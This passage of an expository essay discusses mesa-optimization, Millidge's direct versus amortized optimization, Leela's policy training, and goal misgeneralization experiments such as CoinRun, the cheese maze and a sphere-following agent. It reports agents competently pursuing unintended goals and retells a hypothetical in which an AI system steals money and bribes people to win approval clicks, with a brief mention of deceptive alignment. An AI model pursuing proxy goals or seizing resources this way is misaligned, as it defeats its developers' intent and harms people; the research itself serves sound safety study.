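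If so, a system can be dangerous without meeting the definition. Barnett would rather talk about "malign generalization", where a system trained for one objective does something so bad after deployment that we would have preferred it to fail completely. This covers networks that use rules of thumb to pursue the wrong thing, without searching.

One reader replied to Barnett's post by comparing three imaginary prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol reads and socializes, and would leave only if she came across an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour planning his escape. Psychologically, Bob is much closer to Carol, but a prison architect should treat him like Alice. Five layers of security that each work 90% of the time will hold Carol with 99.999% certainty, because all five would have to fail at once by chance, whereas Bob can arrange for them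 to fail together.

A system doesn't need to optimize all the time for the optimization to matter. Leela's moves come from a mixture of look-ahead and learned heuristics, which doesn't by itself rule out mesa-optimization. Leela would qualify as a mesa-optimizer if a substantial part of its behaviour came from search directed at an objective, but no such objective has yet been found in the network.

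Participants in the discussion also disagreed about what "explicit" means. Another reader asked why an objective stored in a neural network's weights shouldn't count as explicit. Barnett replied that an objective is explicit only if one can extract it easily, and predicted that extracting a coherent one from a human brain would be very difficult. The Sokoban network meets this standard fairly well. Researchers can read the values of its routes directly from the path channels, although they had to study the dynamics of the whole mechanism to understand why it favours short routes.

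One of Hubinger's co-authors replied that the paper makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, which the co-author was happy to give up, is that agents are well described as optimizers. The second is that a system's goals will in general differ from the reward used to select it, however the system represents those goals. The co-author agreed that the practical worry is broader than mesa-optimization, but thought that dropping all theory about goals would go too far. They thought solutions would probably come from a definite view of how agents work, which would give researchers a structure to exploit.

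The best reason to define "mesa-optimizer" strictly is that researchers then know what to look for, which they would not if the label applied to every network that behaved badly. If a network has a search procedure and a separate objective, they can look for both, read the objective and perhaps correct it. But a strict definition can also mislead. Barnett warned that tools for extracting a network's objective will work badly if the network has no clean objective to extract. A developer who used such a tool and found nothing might conclude that the system was safe, when it could still behave badly without a clean objective.

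## Does search that has been trained into the weights lack coherent goals?

Nobody has found an objective inside Leela's policy network, and one argument from the AI safety literature suggests we shouldn't expect to find one. Training taught the network to reproduce the results of a search, which only requires turning positions into moves, so the goal that guided the search need not appear inside the network. If this reasoning is right, step 3 of the risk argument, that the network represents an objective, will often fail for networks trained this way.

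### Direct and amortized optimization

The argument relies on a distinction that Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, drew between two ways of arriving at a good action. A direct optimizer works out what to do when the situation arises. If U(s, a) measures how good action a is in situation s, a direct optimizer computes

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a U(s, a)$$

MCTS is a standard example, although it only approximates the maximum because it can't explore every line.

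An amortized optimizer learns in advance how to produce good answers. Developers collect a dataset D of situations paired with good answers, and training looks for the parameters φ that let a function f reproduce those answers:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,\,a^*) \sim D}\big[L(f_\phi(s),\, a^*)\big]$$

Here L measures how far the function's output is from the recorded answer. In a new situation, the trained network computes f(s) in a forward pass. U may have helped to produce the answers in D, but it doesn't appear in this formula. (Millidge's formulas are for estimating unknown quantities from data, but the idea also applies to actions.) The method is called "amortized" because the large amount of work needed to collect the answers and train on them is spread over many later uses, each of which takes little computation.

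With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best action, whereas an amortized optimizer would find the best possible description of its dataset. If every expert in the data overlooked the same move, an amortized optimizer that copied them perfectly would overlook it too.

Millidge also counts model-free reinforcement learning, the method that produced the Sokoban network, as amortized. Rewards change the policy during training, but on this account the finished policy acts without calculating how much reward each option would bring.

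### What Leela's policy learns to match

Leela's training follows the method of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* explains how the search works. Each visit starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q + c \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1 + N}$$

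Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move. In the simplest version, an evaluation is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. The other term is a bonus for moves the search has rarely tried. It depends on the policy network's probability for the move, P, the move's visit count, N, the position's total visits, and a constant, c. When a visit reaches a new position, the network's value head evaluates it and the search updates the averages for the moves that led there. After a set number of visits, the engine plays the most visited move.

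Training then uses the visits as a target for the policy network. In the formula given by *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026), a temperature setting can make the target sharper or flatter. At a temperature of 1, the target π(a) for each move is its share of the visits. The policy's own probabilities p(a) are scored by cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{policy}} = -\sum_a \pi(a) \log p(a)$$

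Suppose a search makes 800 visits, of which 700 go to move A, 60 to move B and 40 to move C. The targets are 0.875, 0.075 and 0.05. If the policy network gives these moves 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its loss is

$$-(0.875 \ln 0.6 + 0.075 \ln 0.3 + 0.05 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.652$$

The loss reaches its minimum of 0.461 only when the policy matches the visit shares exactly, so gradient descent raises the probability of A and lowers the other two.

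This loss has no term for winning. If C forced mate but the search had missed it, training would still push C's probability down from 0.1 towards 0.05. If engineers had set the search to lose as quickly as possible, the loss would have the same formula, and the policy would learn to lose.

However, this is only the policy's part of the training objective. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained AlphaZero on a combined loss. Apart from a term that discourages large parameters, it is

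$$L = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a) \log p(a)$$

where z is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction of it. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe several such value terms for a later generation of Leela networks. The policy and value outputs share most of the network, so training does fill the shared layers with information about who is winning. But the policy loss favours using that information only where it helps to match the search.

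### Why copying might be safer

Millidge argues that amortized optimizers are probably much safer than direct ones. One reason is that they don't use an objective when they act. They repeat and generalize behaviour that worked in training, so what they do depends on the training data as well as the reward.

Another reason is that amortized players depend on their training data for their competence. A chess program that runs MCTS needs only the rules and enough computing power to find moves unlike those it has played before. An amortized player needs millions of games, and its skill in unfamiliar positions depends on how well the network generalizes. Millidge expects its behaviour to stay fairly close to what it learned, and expects extra computing power to make it imitate the data more faithfully. If the data contain little dangerous behaviour, closer imitation should also make the player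 safer.

His example is asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to align AI. The model learned from text written by people today, so the better it models that text, the better it will imitate what they would guess such a book says, and those guesses may be wrong.

Millidge recognizes that both reasons could fail. He describes the danger of mesa-optimization as the possibility that, for some problems, the best way to reproduce good answers is to solve the problem afresh each time, so training might build a direct optimizer inside the network. But tree search needs many repeated steps and branches, and a forward pass has a fixed length and no loops. He therefore thought it would be quite hard for a powerful mesa-optimizer to form inside a forward pass, though he was fairly uncertain.

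Most of the argument depends on this last claim. "Amortized" describes how training produced a network, and "direct" describes what a system computes when it acts, so a network could be both. The other two reasons apply only if the network contains no direct optimizer, which people who worry about mesa-optimization doubt. One critic objected that Millidge had made broad claims about the safety of amortized systems and mentioned this exception only in a postscript.

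### How much of a search can a network absorb?

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (originally titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could copy a search program. They took 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained transformers to predict the estimate for a given position and move.

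The largest network had 270 million parameters and reached a Lichess rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against humans, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so it can't have memorized most of the answers.

The same paper compares Leela with and without its search:

| Player | How it chooses a move | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
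| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leela, policy only | Takes the most probable move | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | Evaluates the position after each legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with MCTS | Runs 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | Predicts the value of each legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, the teacher | Searches for 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

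The programs differ in their inputs and training, so the fairest comparison is between the three versions of Leela, which use a convolutional network rather than the transformer that Jenner's team studied. The network plays strongly without search, but 400 MCTS simulations add 566 rating points. By the usual rating formula, the version with MCTS would score about 96% against the policy alone.

Ruoss and colleagues' agent predicts the value of each legal move and picks the highest, which is direct optimization one move deep, using a learned estimate. They also trained small policy-only networks to copy Stockfish's chosen move, and only this version chooses a move without comparing predicted results. The policy-only networks solved 65.7% of a smaller puzzle set, compared with 83.3% for small networks that predicted move values. The main reason for the gap seems to be that each position provides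 only one best move to learn from but many move values.

Later searchless networks did better. Monroe and Chalmers trained a policy that reached 2347 on roughly the same scale with about a thirtieth of the computation. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tests another searchless network in situations unlike its training data and presents the results as evidence of compositionality, the ability to combine familiar knowledge in new ways. If that interpretation is right, a copy may also play competently in positions that don't closely resemble its training data.

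### Playing without a plan

An agent with a coherent goal should at least finish a game it has already won, but Ruoss and colleagues found that their chess agent sometimes didn't. In one position, it could have forced mate in three but chose a knight move that led to mate in five instead. The slower mate would have been harmless if the agent had followed through, but it has no memory of its previous moves. It can therefore switch between winning plans without completing any of them, and it occasionally draws or even loses. The researchers eventually let Stockfish choose the move whenever the agent's top five moves all looked certain to win.

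This doesn't show that the agent lacks a goal. The training data gave every forced mate a value of 100%, however many moves it took, so the agent had no reason to prefer a quick mate. It was maximizing the value it had learned to predict, which left out the number of moves to mate, and that number matters for winning. Leela has an output that estimates how many moves are left in the game, which could help a program distinguish progress from delay.

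Conversely, a network's moves can look like parts of one plan even though it has no memory of a plan. Monroe and Chalmers gave their largest network a position from a famous game by the grandmaster Nigel Short, who marched his king up the board to join the attack. The network chose the right move at each of White's turns. It does not carry a plan from one move to the next, but it could find each step separately if each was the best move in its position. Consistent play, like inconsistent play, therefore tells us little about whether a network contains an objective.

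### Can a copy inherit the goal?

Visit shares don't mention winning, but they come from a search that tries to win. In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020), Grill and colleagues showed that AlphaZero's visit shares approximate the solution to

$$\bar{\pi} = \arg\max_y \Big[\sum_a Q(a)\, y(a) - \lambda_N\, \mathrm{KL}(p, y)\Big]$$

Here y is a possible set of move probabilities, and the sum is the average value of the moves that y would choose. The KL term measures how far y departs from the policy network's probabilities p, and its weight λ shrinks as the search makes more visits. The search therefore favours moves with good winning chances while staying fairly close to what the policy network suggested. A policy that learns to match the visit shares is learning approximate solutions to a problem whose objective includes winning.

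One can even work backward from the visit counts to the moves' relative values. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out that, at the solution, a move's value plus its exploration bonus is essentially the same for every move. Suppose the policy in the 800-visit example also guided the search, and c is 1. The bonuses for A, B and C are then about 0.024, 0.139 and 0.069. For the totals to be equal, A's value must be about 0.115 higher than B's and 0.045 higher than C's. C's value is therefore higher than B's, but B got more visits because the policy had given it a higher probability to begin with.

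The objective shapes the training targets, and a policy that matched them in every position would play as if it were trying to win. But the network wouldn't need to contain an objective to do this. A table of the visit shares for every possible chess position would match the targets perfectly just by looking up answers. A real network couldn't store such a table, so it must use a more compact method, and the loss doesn't specify which. It might represent an objective and search for moves that achieve it, or it might use a large set of chess-specific judgments.

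A policy can also copy behavior from the search that has little to do with the search's goal. MCTS tries some moves that look inferior, in case they are better than expected. *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates* (Soemers, Piette and colleagues, 2019) notes that a policy trained to mimic the search is likely to explore to a similar extent. In the example, the policy learns to play C 5% of the time, even if the search visited C only to check that A was better.

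Positions where the copying fails can help distinguish an inherited goal from copied answers. A network that had inherited the search's goal might still make mistakes, but we would expect them to look like failed attempts to win. In the forgotten puzzles, the training search almost always favours the winning move, but Leela plays something safer, sometimes when it has almost nothing left to lose. This suggests that Leela copied habits from the search, though it doesn't rule out a weak objective among them.

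### Can a copy outgrow its data?

Critics of Millidge's argument point out that any system can be described as modelling a distribution. A ruthless strategist's behaviour can be written as a probability for each action in each situation, and a good enough model of that distribution would be just as ruthless. So we can't infer from this description whether a system is safe unless we know what the distribution contains. A defender replied that Millidge's claim is still informative because it implies that modelling today's text more accurately won't produce a textbook from 2100.

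Training on a fixed dataset of a teacher's answers does seem to limit how strong a network can become. Ruoss and colleagues say this training is unlikely to produce a player that significantly outperforms the teacher, and their best network remained well below Stockfish, its teacher.

AlphaZero's training data improved as it learned. The search found better moves than the policy network could find alone, and training copied those moves into the policy. The improved policy then guided a stronger search, which produced better data. Silver and colleagues started AlphaZero from random play, without human games, and it reached superhuman strength at chess within 24 hours. In each round the policy learned from the data available, but over many rounds its play surpassed the level of the early data.

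A reader of Millidge's post made a similar point about computing power. Developers with far more of it would mostly give a reinforcement learning agent more experience rather than keep fitting the same dataset. With enough varied experience, the data would eventually include the unwanted solutions that a direct optimizer might find, and the agent could learn them. Removing those solutions from the data might be as hard as keeping a direct optimizer away from them.

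This weakens the safety argument but doesn't fully refute it. After training, the policy network can't search further when given more time, because it makes one forward pass of fixed length, whereas MCTS keeps searching for as long as it runs. If an amortized system gains a dangerous skill during training, developers have a chance to find it before anyone uses the system.

### How much search fits in a forward pass?

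Leela's policy network has only 15 layers, so it can't evaluate hundreds of positions one after another, whereas AlphaZero's search examined about 80,000 positions a second. But every layer processes all 64 squares at once, which lets Leela follow a line for about five moves and develop more than one line. A fixed forward pass therefore limits how deep a search can go but doesn't rule out search. One reader of Millidge's post doubted that anyone knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs, and wasn't confident in ruling out feed-forward networks, which have no loops. Another thought that meaningful deliberation plausibly needs some kind of repetition, leaving aside extremely deep networks.

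Ruoss and colleagues reasoned that a transformer might carry out successive steps of a search in successive layers, so they varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same. Networks with 8 layers solved 79.5% of the puzzles, those with 16 solved 81.3%, and those with 32 solved 79.5%. If extra layers allowed deeper search, we might expect the improvement to continue past 16 layers. But the deeper networks also had to be narrower, which may have cancelled out the benefit.

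A system can do more computation over many forward passes than in one. A language model takes each word, or part of a word, that it writes as input, so later passes can build on earlier ones. Millidge recognized that a mesa-optimizer might form across passes in this way, especially if the model has a scratchpad or other external memory. His argument about the fixed forward pass therefore offers little reassurance about models that reason at length before they answer.

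### A planner with no search to copy

The Sokoban network is hard to reconcile with the idea that amortized training produces only a direct mapping from situations to actions. Its training was amortized in Millidge's sense and gave it no search results to imitate, yet it builds and compares routes on new levels. Applying Millidge's classification to the training method alone would probably have led to the wrong prediction.

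The network doesn't fully fit the description of a direct optimizer either, since nobody has found it scoring complete plans and choosing the best one. Its plans also fade on much larger boards, as we would expect if its competence were tied to the levels it trained on. But strengthening a few sets of weights extended those plans, so the network had learned a more general procedure than its performance on large boards suggested.

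*Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* (2023), a restatement of Millidge's post by another writer, treats direct and amortized optimization as two ends of a spectrum. The Sokoban network would then be somewhere in the middle, because its procedure was learned in advance but assembles and compares routes at run time. Leela's policy network would be closer to the amortized end, although its look-ahead keeps it from being purely amortized. On this view, knowing that a network is amortized isn't enough to tell us whether step 3 holds. We also need to know how much it compares options when it acts, and by what measure.

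### The goal of the whole engine

Leela's developers built its policy network to work inside Monte Carlo tree search, which has an explicit objective. The network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and the search compares where those moves lead. The goal-directedness therefore belongs to the combination, and the engine would still have an objective even if researchers proved that the policy network contains none.

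The search also depends on what the network has learned. In one game described by Monroe and Chalmers, an engine using a Leela-type network was losing to Stockfish but managed to build a fortress, a defence that the stronger side can't break down. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still rated its advantage at +7, when an advantage of +3 normally wins more than 99% of the time. Monroe and Chalmers' largest network, with no search, put the chance of a draw at 76.3% and assigned a 92.8% probability to the only move that held the draw. A program with an explicit objective can therefore search for a very long time and still misjudge how close it is to reaching that objective.

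Because people wrote the engine's search, its objective is easier to inspect than one hidden in a network's weights. But people can also write a search around a network that has no coherent goals of its own, and the resulting system will be goal-directed. For example, a developer can have a language model write many answers, score them with a separate model, and keep the one with the highest score. This is direct optimization, and it requires no change to the language model.

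Millidge expected advanced AI to combine the two approaches but rely mostly on amortized optimization. He thinks people are similar, acting out of habit in familiar situations and planning when a problem is new and important enough. Showing that such a system's trained network has no goals would address only part of the risk, because the program around the network could supply them.

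## Can a network pursue the wrong goal without searching?

A network that does no search may pose a risk even if nobody builds a search around it. Barnett proposed worrying about "malign generalization" and not only about mesa-optimizers, and later described an agent that follows simple rules yet steers competently to the wrong place. If trained networks can behave this way, step 5 of the risk argument, that the network's goal differs from the intended one in a way that matters, can hold even where the steps about look-ahead and search fail.

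### A lander that steers by colour

On each pass through a loop, Barnett's agent identifies which of several situations it is in and performs the action stored for that situation. It never generates or scores options.

His example is Lunar Lander, a simple game in which an agent fires thrusters to bring a spacecraft down on a landing pad. What makes a patch of ground the pad is that it lies between two flags, but in Barnett's version the pad is also red in every training run. Training might then produce rules like these:

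| Position of the red ground | Left thruster | Right thruster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

The rules don't include flags, but this makes no difference in training. If the agent later flies over a blue pad and a red crater, it steers smoothly into the crater.

Barnett pointed out that the agent has located the red ground correctly, even if it seems to mistake the crater for the pad, so learning more about the terrain wouldn't fix the problem.

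Three thruster rules are harmless, but Barnett argued that the same outer loop could call very powerful subroutines, such as one that proves theorems or one that finds the fastest route to Paris. A reader objected that finding the fastest route is a search. Barnett agreed, but attributed the failure to the outer loop, which picks the wrong subroutine for the situation. He wasn't claiming that a highly capable agent could do without search.

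Hubinger replied that such an agent still fits the mesa-optimization framework, as an optimizer whose objective switches with the situation. He thought a fixed list of cases should be fairly easy to read out of a network, and he worried more about objectives that change in a feedback loop with the optimization itself. Barnett answered with the example of a person who has instructions to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One can invent an objective that this person maximizes, but it wouldn't explain anything the instructions don't already explain.

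Their more important disagreement was about danger. Hubinger accepted that simple agents can stay capable while losing the intended objective, but thought that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk would need optimization, though he was "pretty uncertain". Shah, another alignment researcher, generally agreed with Barnett that a powerful agent could be following heuristics. He had already called it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the sense of the 2019 paper. (This is not independent support, because Barnett had written his earlier post just after a conversation with Shah.)

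### Running past the coin

Barnett's lander was a thought experiment, but in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained real networks that fail in the same way. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent behaves competently in new conditions, but its behaviour serves a different goal from the one its developers intended to train. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or acts at random.

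Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end. The reward was correct throughout, which is why *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still uses this game to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is specified perfectly.

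The failure can be hard to see in the agent's score, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin on the way. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

An agent trying to reach the wall and one trying to move right would behave the same way in ordinary levels, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and passed through every time. Yet the network's critic, the part that learns to predict future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. If the agent had been choosing moves toward positions its critic rated highly, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. As with the Sokoban network's value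 head, inferring the agent's goal from the critic would give the wrong answer.

In another of their games, the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

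### How sure can we be that these agents don't search?

Langosco and colleagues say that their work neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimization, and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it. They did not look inside the networks for search. Shah had earlier assumed that a small network without loops does no explicit search. But Leela's policy network has no loops either, and it looks ahead, so we can't tell from the architecture alone whether a network searches.

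The agents' behaviour is better evidence that they don't search for ways to reach their goals. A planner that could predict the results of its moves would have little reason to chase pictures of keys it already has, but an agent attracted to anything that looks like a key would chase them. These agents probably don't search, although nobody has shown this with the methods researchers used on Leela and the Sokoban network.

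*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) avoids the question by defining goal misgeneralization through behaviour. A model is capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well, and its behaviour is consistent with the goal of doing a task if it does the task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour in new conditions fits some other goal. The model needn't represent a goal internally. The paper treats mesa-optimization as one type of goal misgeneralization.

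In their main example, an agent in a three-dimensional world has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot was often present and visited the spheres in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a bad order. The agent followed this bot too and lost points repeatedly, even though its input included the reward it had just received. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and lost far fewer points.

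Another agent played a game in which apples earn points, monsters take points away, and shields protect against monsters but earn nothing themselves. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are almost always around. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not do this.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization. The examples show that it is possible, but they are weak evidence of how often to expect it. The sphere agent is stronger evidence, because other researchers had built it for a different purpose.

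### Cheese or corner?

Langosco's team also trained a network to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined a version trained only on mazes with the cheese in a 5 × 5 region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the top-right corner. It rarely gets stuck anywhere else, according to *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, so it can still navigate mazes.

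Mini and colleagues tested whether the mouse's choice of route is predictable, using about 5,000 mazes in which it reaches a square where the two routes part. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the parting square to the cheese, and the number of steps from that square to the cheese.

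The straight-line distance from the parting square to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. This is odd for a planner, because cheese behind a wall can be one square away but take twenty steps to reach. It suggests that the mouse is drawn to cheese that is visibly close, much as Barnett's lander is drawn to red ground.

The network has 3.5 million parameters. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, and 11 of them track where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in those 11 channels with activations from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the parting square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

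Setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a large positive value could also redirect the mouse. The mouse then often went to the corresponding part of the maze, though this worked less well for places far from its usual path to the corner. On small mazes, the mouse's average probability of taking each step straight towards the chosen square was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

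Mini and colleagues describe the network's goal representations as retargetable. A reader asked why they treated a channel as part of the network's motivation when it might only record where the cheese is. This is a good question, because writing in a false location could send the mouse somewhere new while it was still seeking the cheese. The same doubt would apply to a Sokoban experiment that wrote a target onto an empty square. Redirecting a network through its internal target signal is also not by itself evidence of search, since the mouse can be redirected this way and its behaviour looks more like attraction than planning.

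*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a follow-up with several kinds of target, found no channels specialized for particular targets. But adding the same number to every value in a channel was enough to redirect the agent completely.

It is unclear whether the mouse has one goal or two. Its behaviour might fit a single formula that values being near the corner, adds a bonus for cheese and discounts later rewards. Members of the team allowed for this, but suspected that several heuristics whose influence varies with the situation would describe the network more naturally. This is the same dispute as Barnett's with Hubinger, except that researchers can inspect this network's internals.

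### Habits that add up to a ranking

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested whether heuristics that depend on context can produce consistent preferences. The study used 108 agents, all image-processing networks that navigate small mazes. Each agent trained to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, and most then trained on a second object. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which one it reached first in 100 attempts per pair.

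They gave every object a score for each agent and asked whether the scores could predict its choices by the rule

$$\Pr(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would break this rule. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the more popular object in the rest. They were right in 89.73% of cases, although training had never required the agents to choose between such pairs.

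Agents were usually influenced more by shape than by colour, and their preferences also depended on training history. They kept some preference for the first object's features after the second stage of training, even when those features no longer led to reward. If the two objects shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew, and the preference for the new object's other feature increased much less than it otherwise would have.

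Hubinger and colleagues left open whether a coherent objective requires search. These agents suggest that it doesn't, at least for the weak coherence needed to rank objects. But averaging over 100 mazes would hide the kind of dependence on layout that Mini and colleagues found. Brown and Young, too, studied the agents' choices rather than looking for search inside them.

### More varied training

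All these agents were trained in situations where the right goal and the wrong one led to the same behaviour. Adding some situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour is the obvious remedy, and it often works. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. But the maze agents kept using location as a guide until the cheese's position varied over quite a large region.

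*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare counterexamples may not be enough to correct a wrong goal. Ordinary training maximizes average reward. If the coin is away from the end in only one level in a thousand, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.1% of the reward it could get. Training that falls slightly short of the best average may never correct this behavior. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and what the agent gets there. Training that minimizes the largest regret would give full weight to that one level.

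The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes average return, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest regret. In its grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust, although they didn't always find the policy the theory requires. These methods also need training levels in which pursuing the wrong goal leads to different behavior from pursuing the intended one. Shah and colleagues regard anticipating all the relevant variety as the core difficulty, since so many features of the world stay fixed during training.

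### If a test for look-ahead finds nothing

Even if an auditor applied Jenner's patching methods to the CoinRun agent and found no trace of future moves, the agent would still run past the coin. Steps 1 to 3 describe one way a network can arrive at a harmful goal, so evidence against them rules out that way but not the others. Similarly, finding that Leela's look-ahead is shallow is little evidence of which ends its many habits serve in unfamiliar positions.

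Watching behaviour isn't enough either, because an agent with the wrong goal may behave correctly until conditions change. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that one has to look inside language-model agents as well as test them. Given the maze and coin experiments, that inspection should cover what attracts a network as well as whether it plans.

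### New means to the wrong end

Search would still make a wrong goal more dangerous. Suppose an obstacle in a CoinRun level blocks the path to the right, and the only route to the end starts by going left. An agent with a habit of moving right would keep hitting the obstacle until time ran out, unless training had taught it to take such detours. A planner whose goal was the end of the level could work out the route, as the Sokoban network does when researchers put a wall across its path.

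Shah and colleagues tell a story with the same structure and much higher stakes. A company trains an AI system to write changes to software, and people approve the good ones by clicking a button. The system's goal turns out to be getting the clicks, and it finds that it could steal money and bribe people to click. Shah and colleagues consider the story quite implausible as written, but it illustrates Garriga-Alonso's worry that a planner may seize resources because they help with almost any goal.

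*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes the same effect in an agent that plans with a model of the world and a separate model of reward. Better predictions normally help such an agent in new situations, but if its model of reward is biased, they help it plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

Some evidence shows how much search helps in unfamiliar conditions, though it comes from search procedures that people wrote. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) studied MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to predict how a game unfolds and runs Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) on its predictions. Agents with search scored 7.4 percentage points higher than agents without it. In a simplified Pac-Man, searching with a perfect simulator helped more when the agent had trained on few mazes. But when the researchers replaced MCTS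 with breadth-first search, performance collapsed. MCTS mostly follows moves that the policy already favours, whereas breadth-first search tries every move and so reaches situations that the learned model predicts badly. Search therefore helps an agent in unfamiliar situations only if its model of the world is still accurate there.

Evaluating options can also prevent mistakes. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose targets and then estimate whether each is worth pursuing. Such an agent may propose a misgeneralized target, but its estimator can reject it. However, an estimator that had learned to value the end of the level would accept the wrong target every time.

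Separate experiments have studied wrong goals and planning. Langosco's team produced networks that pursued wrong goals, but did not look for planning in them. The Sokoban researchers found planning in networks where they had not tried to produce a wrong goal.

### Do heuristics fail safely?

One could accept all of this and still worry mainly about search, arguing that heuristics' failures are easy to notice and limited in their effects. Hubinger's reply to Barnett suggests a similar view. On this view, a mouse in the wrong corner is easy to spot, and its habits won't lead it to do anything it has never practised. It also can't be deceptively aligned, because that would require predicting the effects of training.

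Heuristics tend to be weaker outside familiar conditions. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) finds that AlphaZero, like Leela, plays considerably worse without search, and suggests that its policy network may not generalize to rarely visited positions. If an agent's skill fails along with its goal, it is malfunctioning in the ordinary way rather than competently pursuing the wrong goal.

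But an agent can keep its skills while pursuing the wrong goal. The sphere agent scored worse than chance because it could still navigate. Another of Shah and colleagues' agents earned reward by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. As it got better at chopping, it cleared almost all of them, then earned hardly any reward for a long time before it learned restraint. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, it drove the trees extinct, and no later learning could bring them back. The agent could do this permanent damage without planning, just by continuing a habit that had always been rewarded.

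These failures are also easier to see in hindsight. The CoinRun agent collects most of the moved coins, and the shield collector behaves well for its first 25 steps. The researchers knew where to look because they had created the difference between training and testing. Testing one trained network may not even show how the next will behave. In another of Langosco's mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Researchers later repeated the experiment many times. They traced this preference to an arbitrary choice of which colour channel the network uses to detect its goal, and found that about one agent in 500 had learned an unusual way to solve the task.

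## Would larger and more general systems search more, and for what?

Each network described so far does one narrow job, and most have fewer parameters than a small language model. Mesa-optimization is mainly a concern for much larger systems that handle many kinds of task. Researchers have debated since 2019 whether training such systems would favour internal search, and more recently have looked for planning inside language models.

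### When is search worth learning?

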